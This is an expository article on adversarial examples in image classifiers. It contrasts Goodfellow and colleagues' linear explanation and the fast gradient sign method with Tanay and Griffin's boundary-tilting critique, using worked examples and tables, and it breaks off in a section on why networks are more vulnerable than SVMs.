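# Boundary tilting and the linear explanation of adversarial examples

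## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the puzzle of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, chosen perturbation so that a classifier changes its answer although a person would not. The input is usually a photograph. For example, an attacker might shift the pixel values by amounts too small to see, causing a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly to label it an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and researchers have disagreed about its cause ever since. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed it to near-linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that linearity is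 not enough to explain the effect, and that adversarial examples arise when the surface separating the classes lies close to the data.

The problem remains unsolved in 2026. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still finds neural networks far less robust than human vision. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

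### Images as points, classifiers as surfaces

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel holds a brightness between 0 and 1, so an image is a list of 784 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Perturbing an image means moving its point. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels) is a point in 3,072 dimensions and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 150,528.

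A classifier divides this space into regions and gives each region a label. The decision boundary is the surface where the label switches. For two classes the simplest classifier is linear. It has a weight vector **w**, with one weight per pixel, and a single number b called the bias, and it computes a score:

s(**x**) = **w** · **x** + b

The dot product **w** · **x** multiplies each pixel of the image **x** by its weight in **w** and adds up the results to give a score. The classifier assigns the image to one class if the score is negative and to the other if it is positive. The boundary, where the score is zero, is a flat surface (a hyperplane) at right angles to **w**.

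The score looks like a distance to the boundary, but it is one only up to a scale. Double **w** and b, and every score doubles while the boundary stays where it was. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, make a good deal of this point, which matters later for regularisation. The true signed distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

d(**x**) = s(**x**) / ‖**w**‖

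An "image" of two pixels, **x** = (0.8, 0.6), gets a score of 2.4 + 2.4 − 2 = 2.8 from a linear classifier with weights **w** = (3, 4) and bias −2. The weight vector has length 5, so the image lies 2.8/5 = 0.56 from the boundary. The shortest path to the boundary runs in the direction opposite to **w** and meets it at about (0.46, 0.15). A step at right angles to **w**, along (4, −3), never reaches the boundary, however long it is.

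The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) makes both norms equal to 1. The single-pixel change is therefore ten times as large as the other in the L-infinity norm, but only about a third as large in the L2 norm.

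Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L-infinity because digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. Tanay and Griffin call this reasonable but arbitrary, since a viewer also notices how many pixels have changed, and they work with L2. The best direction for an attack depends on the norm. It is **w** itself under L2 and the sign of each weight under L-infinity, where every pixel moves by the same amount. In the two-pixel example, lowering both pixels by 0.4 puts the image on the boundary.

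A neural network builds a bent surface out of flat pieces. Its commonest building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, write a small network of m such units, without biases, as

N(**x**) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(**w**ᵢ · **x**, 0)

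Each unit i has its own weight vector **w**ᵢ, and uᵢ sets how much the unit contributes to the output. For a given image, some units are active (positive input) and the rest contribute nothing. If the image changes so little that no unit switches on or off, the network behaves exactly as a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of uᵢ**w**ᵢ over the active units. A larger change switches some units, which gives a different linear function. This network is therefore piecewise linear, as are deeper ReLU networks, which have many more pieces.

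That local weight vector is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. It lists how fast the output rises as each pixel gets brighter. In a linear classifier the gradient is **w** everywhere. In a network it varies from region to region, but at each image it gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, and most attacks follow that direction. Networks with more than two classes compute one score per class and pick the highest, so the boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal.

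### What training asks for

Training sets the weights by minimising a loss, which is an average penalty over the training examples. If y = −1 or y = 1 denotes the correct class, then z = y·s(**x**) is positive when the classifier is right, and the penalty should fall as z grows. Practitioners use smooth substitutes for the number of errors, because that number is flat almost everywhere as the weights vary. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, would have no slope to follow. Two common substitutes are the hinge loss, max(1 − z, 0), and the softplus loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both also penalise correct answers too near the boundary, which builds in some safety margin.

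A classifier flexible enough to drive this loss very low may do so by fitting accidents of the training set, such as a badly written 7 that resembles a 9. This is overfitting, and it usually shows up as better performance on the training examples than on new ones. Regularisation is any addition to training that discourages overfitting. The most important form here is the L2 penalty, which adds λ‖**w**‖² to the loss, so that training favours large weights only when they reduce the original loss enough to offset the penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, is equivalent to the L2 penalty under plain gradient descent.

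The support vector machine (SVM) combines the hinge loss with an L2 penalty. When a hyperplane can separate the two classes perfectly and the penalty is light, the linear SVM finds the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. A large margin therefore guarantees only that the nearest point is far from the boundary, not that the data are far from it on average. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure robustness by this average distance, and a boundary can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

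### Where the data lie

Almost no points in the 784-dimensional input space look like digits. A point picked at random looks like television static. Real images lie on or near a lower-dimensional part of the space called the data submanifold.

Principal component analysis gives a rough idea of how thin the data distribution is. The method finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Melamed and colleagues ran it on the whole of MNIST and found 90% of the variance in 86 of the 784 directions and 95% in 153. The other 631 directions account for the remaining 5%. For CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95%. The data hardly vary along the remaining directions, called low-variance directions, so the training examples contain little information about them.

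Principal components describe flat subspaces, and the real submanifold is surely curved, so these counts probably overstate its dimension. Salvatore and colleagues used distances between neighbouring images to estimate the dimension of single CIFAR-10 classes and got about 20. An on-manifold perturbation stays within the submanifold and turns one plausible image into another, while an off-manifold perturbation leaves it. Far more directions leave the submanifold than stay within it.

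### The puzzle

Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The search repeatedly found small perturbations that worked, both on networks for digits and on large networks for photographs. More surprisingly, an image built to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data.

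On MNIST, the perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel. Accuracy on the perturbed images was 0% by construction, since the search chose perturbations that caused misclassification. By contrast, Gaussian noise of the same size hardly raised the error rate. Even with noise about sixteen times larger (standard deviation 1), which made the digits hard for a person to read, the network classified 51% of them correctly.

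Geometry partly explains why random noise must be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's decision. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an image. An attacker can reach it with a step of length r straight toward it. Random noise moves the image in a random direction, and only the component toward the boundary counts. In d dimensions, the squared components of a step of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the component toward the boundary is typically about 1/√d. Random noise must therefore be about √d times larger than the attack. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this for linear classifiers and extended it to curved boundaries whose curvature is small enough. The factor is 28 for MNIST and about 400 for the ImageNet photographs in the paper's experiments.

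They also studied an intermediate case, where the attacker may search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The predicted factor is then √(d/m), and their measurements on four networks agreed with it to within about 10% on average. If m is a hundredth of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a large photograph.

So resistance to random noise is no evidence that the boundary is far from the images. The boundary can be very close to every image, and random noise will still almost never push an image across it. It is still puzzling that the boundary is so close.

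One might suspect the data. Perhaps the classes nearly touch, and any boundary between them has to pass near the images on both sides. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked by finding, for every training image, the nearest training image with a different label:

| Dataset | Typical attack size (L-infinity) | Smallest distance between classes (L-infinity) |
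|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |

The gap is about seven times the size of the attack in both cases. For two other image sets, the ratio was three or more after the authors excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

They then proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign every input to the class with the nearest member. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the image's own class is still the nearest and its label stays the same. The measurements cover finite samples, while the theorem assumes the gap holds for every image the source could produce, so together they don't quite prove that a perfect classifier exists for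 digits or photographs in general. But they make it hard to attribute adversarial examples to the benchmarks.

Ordinary training does not produce a robust classifier. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean test images and 0% robust accuracy for perturbations of up to 8/255 in L-infinity. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated size.

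Tanay and Griffin call this the adversarial examples paradox. A network with high test accuracy appears to have separated the classes well, yet a tiny change to almost any image in any class can make the network put it in another class. Overfitting in the usual sense doesn't seem to explain this, because these networks do well on new images.

### Pockets, like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues at first briefly suggested that adversarial examples might lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability. The examples would be so rare that a test set never contains one, yet so densely spread through input space that there is one close to every test image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers (fractions), which lie arbitrarily close to every real number, although a real number drawn at random is almost never rational.

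Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into an actual classifier. Its inputs are real numbers and its task is to tell positive from negative. It follows a peculiar rule:

- Answer "positive" for positive irrational numbers and for negative rational ones.
- Answer "negative" for negative irrational numbers and for positive rational ones.

If the test numbers are drawn at random from a continuous range, each is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier scores 100%. It correctly calls √2 = 1.41421356… positive, but it calls 1.4142 negative, because 1.4142 is a fraction, even though the two numbers differ by less than 0.00002. The fraction 1.414213 is closer still, and longer decimal truncations get as close to √2 as we like. Random noise does no harm, because √2 plus a random real number is again irrational with probability 1. Perfect accuracy, immunity to noise and an adversarial example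 beside every input can therefore coexist, which resolves the paradox as a matter of logic.

This is much less satisfying as an account of neural networks. It shows that a classifier could behave this way, but nobody would build that classifier, and the account doesn't explain why gradient descent would arrive at anything similar. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the high nonlinearity of deep networks made the pockets possible, but they described no process that would create them.

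Statisticians at Carnegie Mellon University raised much the same worry when they discussed the paper in November 2014. According to Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), Martin Azizyan observed that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any effect on its error rate. Shalizi agreed, and suggested that it would be hard to prove that a dense set of adversarial dog images exists.

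The literal version is impossible for a ReLU network. The network has finitely many units, so the region it assigns to any class consists of finitely many flat-sided pieces. These pieces can come arbitrarily close to every point in the space only if they fill almost all of it, in which case they are not rare. The pockets would instead have to be small regions of nonzero volume, packed closely enough that every image has one nearby, and something in training would have to create them.

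The guess also doesn't explain the shared failures. If each network's pockets arise by chance from its own complicated boundary, two networks trained on different data should have them in different places, and an image built to fool one should rarely fool the other. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this objection within a year and reported that wrong answers fill broad, continuous regions of input space instead of fine pockets. They proposed that networks are too linear, which is nearly the opposite cause.

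## The case that networks are too linear

A classifier shouldn't respond to brightness changes too small for an 8-bit image to record, but a linear classifier with enough inputs will respond to thousands of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this fact and argued that deep networks are linear enough to share the weakness.

### Small changes that add up

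Take a linear classifier with weight vector **w** and add to an image **x** a perturbation **η** that changes no pixel by more than ε. The new score is

s(**x** + **η**) = s(**x**) + **w** · **η**

The best direction under the L-infinity norm follows the sign of each weight, so an attacker who wants to raise the score adds **η** = ε sign(**w**). Pixel i then contributes ε|wᵢ|. If there are n pixels and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the total is

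**w** · **η** = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

The attacker subtracts the same perturbation to lower the score. Each pixel can change by at most ε regardless of the number of pixels, n, but the shift in the score is proportional to n.

Suppose an image has a score of 2. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts scores into probabilities, turns this into 88% confidence. With m = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the size of the image makes all the difference:

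| Inputs (n) | Shift in score at ε = 0.01 | ε needed to bring a score of 2 to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 3.92 | 0.005 |
| 150,528 (colour photograph) | 753 | 0.00003 |

The attack barely moves the probability with ten inputs, but with the MNIST image's 784 inputs it pushes the score down to −1.92 and the probability to 13%. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.01 at each of those 784 inputs would typically shift the score by only about 0.14.

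The last column is the score divided by the sum of the weights' magnitudes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation twice this size, which negates the score, and calls high dimension a "potential cause" of adversarial examples. The caution is reasonable because the perturbation is small only if the score is small compared with that sum, and Tanay and Griffin object that the score may grow with n as well.

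The table also holds m fixed, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the usual way of initialising a network gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, in proportion to 1/√n, so that signals keep the same size from layer to layer. The shift then grows with √n. A colour photograph has 192 times as many inputs as an MNIST digit, so the shift would be about 14 times as large, not 192 times. In the example above, an ε of about 0.0004 would still cancel the photograph's score, which is a tenth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

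They proved the √n growth for a wide class of ReLU networks with freshly initialised weights. To test whether it survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to up to 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The gradients still grew in proportion to √n and the networks became easier to attack, although strong enough regularisation removed the effect.

Higher resolution also made attacks easier in an experiment on real photographs, where the extra pixels add detail that copied pixels do not. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks on them. At higher resolutions, attacks needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel to succeed. The researchers leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional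 geometry or the design of the networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in plain sight, for example in the faintest bits of a photograph. A classifier of four-pixel images with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and no bias gives a uniformly bright image, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), a score of zero, because the brightness cancels out. Raising the first and third pixels by 0.05 and lowering the other two by 0.05 gives a score of 0.2. A person would still see a nearly uniform bright patch, but the whole score now comes from the faint pattern. In an adversarial photograph, the visible object is likewise a much stronger signal than the perturbation, but the perturbation matches the weights pixel by pixel.

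### From a dot product to a one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues claim that deep networks, though nonlinear, are still close enough to linear for the argument to apply, because of how people design them. Gradient descent works best when a unit's output responds steadily to its input. ReLU and maxout networks are both piecewise linear, with each maxout unit outputting the largest of several linear functions. Older networks used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, leaving gradient descent almost no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore tuned these networks to keep most units in the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a basic tension between making networks easy to train and making them resistant to adversarial perturbations.

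If a network is nearly linear around an image, the gradient can stand in for **w**. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss J for the correct label y. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find how the loss depends on each weight, can just as easily find how it depends on each pixel. The attacker keeps only the sign of each of these numbers, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image:

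**η** = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, **x**, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ∇ₓJ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used took many steps.

For logistic regression, FGSM involves no approximation. As Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) note in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, no attack within the same L-infinity limit does more damage to a linear model. For a deep network, FGSM relies on the slope measured at the image still holding at a distance ε. If the loss surface curved sharply over that distance, a single step along the initial slope would often fail, so the attack's success rate is a rough test of the linear explanation.

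The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying photographs. It labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. The perturbation on its own looks like coloured static, and the network labelled it "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow adds that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication and existed only in the more precise numbers that the network took as input.

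### What the attack did to different models

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several kinds of classifier. The softmax classifier in the table is a linear model with one score per digit, and the maxout networks are deep.

| Model and data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
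| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

They also trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The gradient of a linear score is the same at every image, so FGSM changed every 3 by the same pattern of pixel increases and decreases, and every 7 by the reverse pattern. Logistic regression has no deep layers or complicated boundary, so neither can be necessary for this kind of failure.

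A perturbation of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. That is fair, but the MNIST perturbations are much larger than the one in the panda example.

FGSM could succeed without the network being linear, since a step along the gradient could reach a misclassified region even if the class scores changed nonlinearly along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore took one image of a 4, moved it back and forth along its FGSM direction, and plotted the maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed visibly straight segments. The network gave the right answer only in a narrow interval around the original image, and beyond that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Goodfellow shows a similar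 plot for a photograph of a car, in which the scores stay straight far from the data. Each plot covers only one image, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, report marked nonlinearity along the FGSM direction in other networks.

A linear score also keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary, so a linear classifier should be most confident about inputs that look nothing like its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to their MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The softmax classifier made it on 59.8%.

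A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds most strongly to inputs near a stored centre. Its response fades with distance in every direction, so its output cannot keep growing along any direction as a linear unit's can. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an RBF network still got more than half the digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence falls sharply when they are fooled, which is a much weaker property than classifying the images correctly. RBF units also generalise poorly. When the team tried deeper networks with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist attack, gradient descent could not fit even the training data well. The RBF result fits the linear explanation, but it comes from comparing a weak classifier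 with strong ones, so linearity is not the only difference between them.

Later mathematical work gave the argument firmer support. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the gradient is enough for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Their proof compares three quantities for an input of length √d, where d is the number of inputs:

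- The network's output is typically no larger than about 1.
- The length of its gradient is also about 1.
- The gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d.

Over shorter distances the network is nearly linear, so a step of constant length against the output's sign is enough to reverse it. Relative to the image, the step is about 1/√d, or a quarter of one per cent for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The result holds for very wide hidden layers, as long as the width is not exponential in d. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) had already proved that perturbations of the same relative size exist for random networks whose layers get smaller, but it used many small steps. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming the linear explanation. However, neither proof covers trained networks, because training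 changes the weights.

### Why one network's adversarial examples fool another

The linear explanation won acceptance partly because it accounted for why different networks fail on the same adversarial examples, which had been hard to explain if those examples lay in scattered pockets. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin described it as "currently generally accepted".

On the linear view, a perturbation works if it has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and is long enough. A great many perturbations meet that condition, so the exact position of an adversarial example matters little, and adversarial examples should fill broad, connected regions. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would get from the same data. Because learning algorithms generalise, that classifier's weights come out much the same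 from different training samples. The networks' gradients should then point in similar directions, and the networks should make the same mistakes.

To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. On examples that both the maxout network and the second model got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. If mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the models would agree about 11% of the time. The softmax classifier, which is linear, therefore predicts the deep network's mistakes best, but the RBF network agrees more often than one might expect from a supposedly nonlinear model. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network also has a strong linear component, and they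 concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

Averaging over several networks should help little against adversarial examples if the networks share a direction of weakness instead of each having its own. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, misclassified 91.1% of MNIST digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

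Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how broad the adversarial regions are, using a method based on a geometric argument. If a network were linear and an attacker could use a perturbation k times as long as the shortest one that works, a direction would work as long as its component along the gradient was at least 1/k of its length. For mutually perpendicular directions, the squares of these fractions cannot add up to more than 1, so as many as k² directions could work. An attacker allowed five times the minimum length would have 25 perpendicular directions to choose from.

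On MNIST, with perturbations of L2 length 5, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images, they found only 15 directions that fooled the first network, and about two of these also fooled the second.

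Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. Along the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. An attack that goes slightly past the first boundary will usually cross the second too. But they also constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models, so two vulnerable models can be fooled by different examples.

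Agreement between models is indirect evidence, since they might agree for reasons unrelated to linearity. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, changed the linearity itself. They removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of VGG-19, a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, retrained it briefly, and used the result to build adversarial examples for three networks of other designs. A multi-step version of FGSM with ε = 0.03 fooled those networks 62% to 65% of the time when it used the original VGG-19, and 90% to 93% of the time when it used the more linear version.

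Guo and colleagues got nearly the same improvement without changing the network's predictions. They ran each image forward through the ordinary VGG-19 but ignored the later ReLUs when computing the gradient. But when they removed the ReLUs without retraining, the network became less accurate, and single-step attacks built on it transferred less well than before. They therefore call the hypothesis "partially verified".

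Their experiment is good evidence that what networks share is largely linear. It bears less directly on why each network is vulnerable, and even transfer has other possible explanations. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists similar features and similar decision boundaries alongside similar weights.

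## Where the linear explanation falls short, and its defence

A perturbation of fixed size per pixel shifts a linear classifier's score further as the image gains pixels. Tanay and Griffin began their reply by pointing out that whether this helps an attacker depends on how fast the score itself grows. They also argued that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples, and that the adversarial examples of linear digit classifiers look nothing like those of deep networks.

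### Enlarging the digits

A linear score is a sum over pixels, and so is the shift that an attacker can cause. If the number of pixels doubles while the weights and brightnesses keep the same distributions, both sums double. The ratio between them stays the same, so the extra pixels give the attacker no advantage.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on the MNIST task of telling 3s from 7s. They trained one linear SVM on the original digits and another on digits enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels by linear interpolation. They added weak noise to both sets, up to 0.05 either way on each pixel, to make the images more varied. Then they moved the test digits along each SVM's weight vector, choosing the step length at which that SVM got 99% of them wrong.

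| | 28 × 28 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 40,000 |
| Error on unaltered test digits | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| L2 size of the perturbation | 4.6 | 31 |
| Root-mean-square change per pixel | 0.164 | 0.155 |

The L2 size of the perturbations increases only because there are more pixels. The change per pixel is nearly the same, and the perturbations are equally visible. If the score had stayed fixed while the number of pixels grew 51-fold, a change of about 0.003 per pixel would have been enough. Tanay and Griffin concluded more generally in their 2018 article that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension of the image space.

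### A linear classifier with nothing to exploit

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample. They used 100 by 100 pixel images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the two classes perfectly, including on new images. Its weights were near 0 on the left half and near 1 on the right.

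With weights of exactly 0 and 1 and a bias of −2,500, a black-sided image scores −2,500 and a white-sided one scores +2,500. An attacker who changes each pixel by ε shifts the score by 5,000ε, so reaching the boundary takes ε = 0.5. That turns the whole right half mid-grey, and a person could no longer name the class either. At ε = 1, black becomes white and the image is a member of the other class. Larger images require the same ε. At 200 by 200 pixels, the scores are ±10,000 and the shift is 20,000ε, so reaching the boundary still takes ε = 0.5.

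Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial. Goodfellow and colleagues also made a weaker claim, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, and the counterexample doesn't contradict that. But if only the weaker claim is true, something other than linearity and dimension determines which classifiers are vulnerable, and the linear explanation doesn't identify it.

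### Perturbations that look like digits

Logistic regression on 3s and 7s was important evidence for the linear explanation, since it has no deep layers yet failed on 99% of perturbed digits. Tanay and Griffin doubt that it fails in the same way as GoogLeNet. The perturbation that fools it is easy to see and smooth, and it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean is closer, has exactly that difference as its weight vector. GoogLeNet's perturbation is invisible, fine-grained static with no apparent connection to pandas or gibbons. Low resolution doesn't explain why the digit perturbations are so visible, since they were just as visible when the digits were enlarged.

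Goodfellow and colleagues had found nothing in their MNIST perturbation that a person would connect with 3s and 7s. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the fast gradient sign method, which keeps only the sign of each weight, so a weight of 0.001 at the edge of the image counts as much as a weight of 1 in the middle of a stroke. In a border 3 to 5 pixels wide, the weights are close to zero and their signs look like noise. When Galloway and colleagues used the weights themselves instead of their signs, the averages of the two digits were clearly visible.

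Galloway and colleagues also built a more robust version of the classifier by starting logistic regression from the average 3 minus the average 7 and fine-tuning it with an L2 penalty. At ε = 0.25 its error under attack was 59%, compared with the 99% that Goodfellow and colleagues had reported, while its error on unaltered digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. An attack that followed the gradient instead of its sign, still within 0.25 per pixel, produced almost the same error (58.9%) with less distortion. Galloway and colleagues concede that the resulting images are ambiguous even to a person. If so, many of them barely count as adversarial examples, which are supposed to leave a person's answer unchanged.

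This makes logistic regression on MNIST a poor model of what happens in GoogLeNet. It is weaker evidence against the linear explanation as a whole, because Tanay and Griffin themselves obtained faint, noisy perturbations like GoogLeNet's from linear SVMs with too little regularisation. The kind of perturbation a linear classifier has depends on its weight vector. The dot-product argument works for any weight vector, so it doesn't explain why training would produce a noisy one.

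### Sums that cancel

A defender of the linear explanation can object that enlarging a digit doesn't test the effect of high dimension. Interpolation computes the new pixels from the old 784, so apart from the weak noise the images gain no independent dimensions. Neighbouring pixels then contribute to the score with the same sign, so their contributions add up. Where the pixels vary independently, some contributions may be positive and others negative, and they mostly cancel. The attacker's contributions never cancel, because the attacker chooses the sign of every change.

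If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.5, changing each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 0.5nε. The original score is 0.05n if the pixels add an average of 0.05 each, but typically about 0.25√n in magnitude if each pixel's contribution has a typical size of 0.25 and a random sign.

| Pixels (n) | Score if contributions add up | ε to cancel it | Score if signs are random | ε to cancel it |
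|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 39 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.018 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.0025 |
| 150,528 | 7,526 | 0.1 | 97 | 0.0013 |

Tanay and Griffin are right that dimension makes no difference when the pixels' contributions to the score add up. When the contributions cancel, the score grows as √n, where n is the number of pixels, while the shift caused by a fixed change per pixel grows as n. The change per pixel needed to alter the classification therefore shrinks as 1/√n. Doubling all the weights doubles both the score and the shift, so this result doesn't depend on whether weights shrink in larger networks. Bubeck and colleagues proved the same rate for random two-layer networks.

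Random signs fairly describe the weights of an untrained network, whose predictions are only guesses, so an attacker has no correct answers to overturn. Training aligns the weights with the differences between the classes, so the contributions of those differences to the score add up steadily. The trained classifier's vulnerability depends on how much weight it also puts on patterns unrelated to the class, because the attacker can use those too.

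For example, suppose the weights on the 5,000 noisy pixels in the half-noise problem are +10 or −10 at random, instead of 0, and the bias absorbs their average effect. The noise now moves the score by about 204 (one standard deviation), which is small compared with the margin of 2,500, so the classifier still gets practically every image right. But the attacker can now shift the score by 5,000ε + 50,000ε, so the ε needed for an attack falls from 0.5 to 0.045, a factor of eleven.

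High dimension makes such a classifier possible. The random contributions of the noise grow as √n and the margin grows as n, so the useless weights can be larger in a larger image before they reduce accuracy. If the margin is held at four standard deviations of the noise, the smallest successful ε is about 0.016 for 10,000 pixels and 0.008 for 40,000. However, the geometry does not require a classifier to have useless weights, and Tanay and Griffin's SVM had almost none.

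### Why networks suffer where the SVM did not

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs by copying pixels, which adds no information, and found that their networks became easier to attack. They attribute this to the classifiers rather than the data, since higher resolution should, if anything, make recognition easier.

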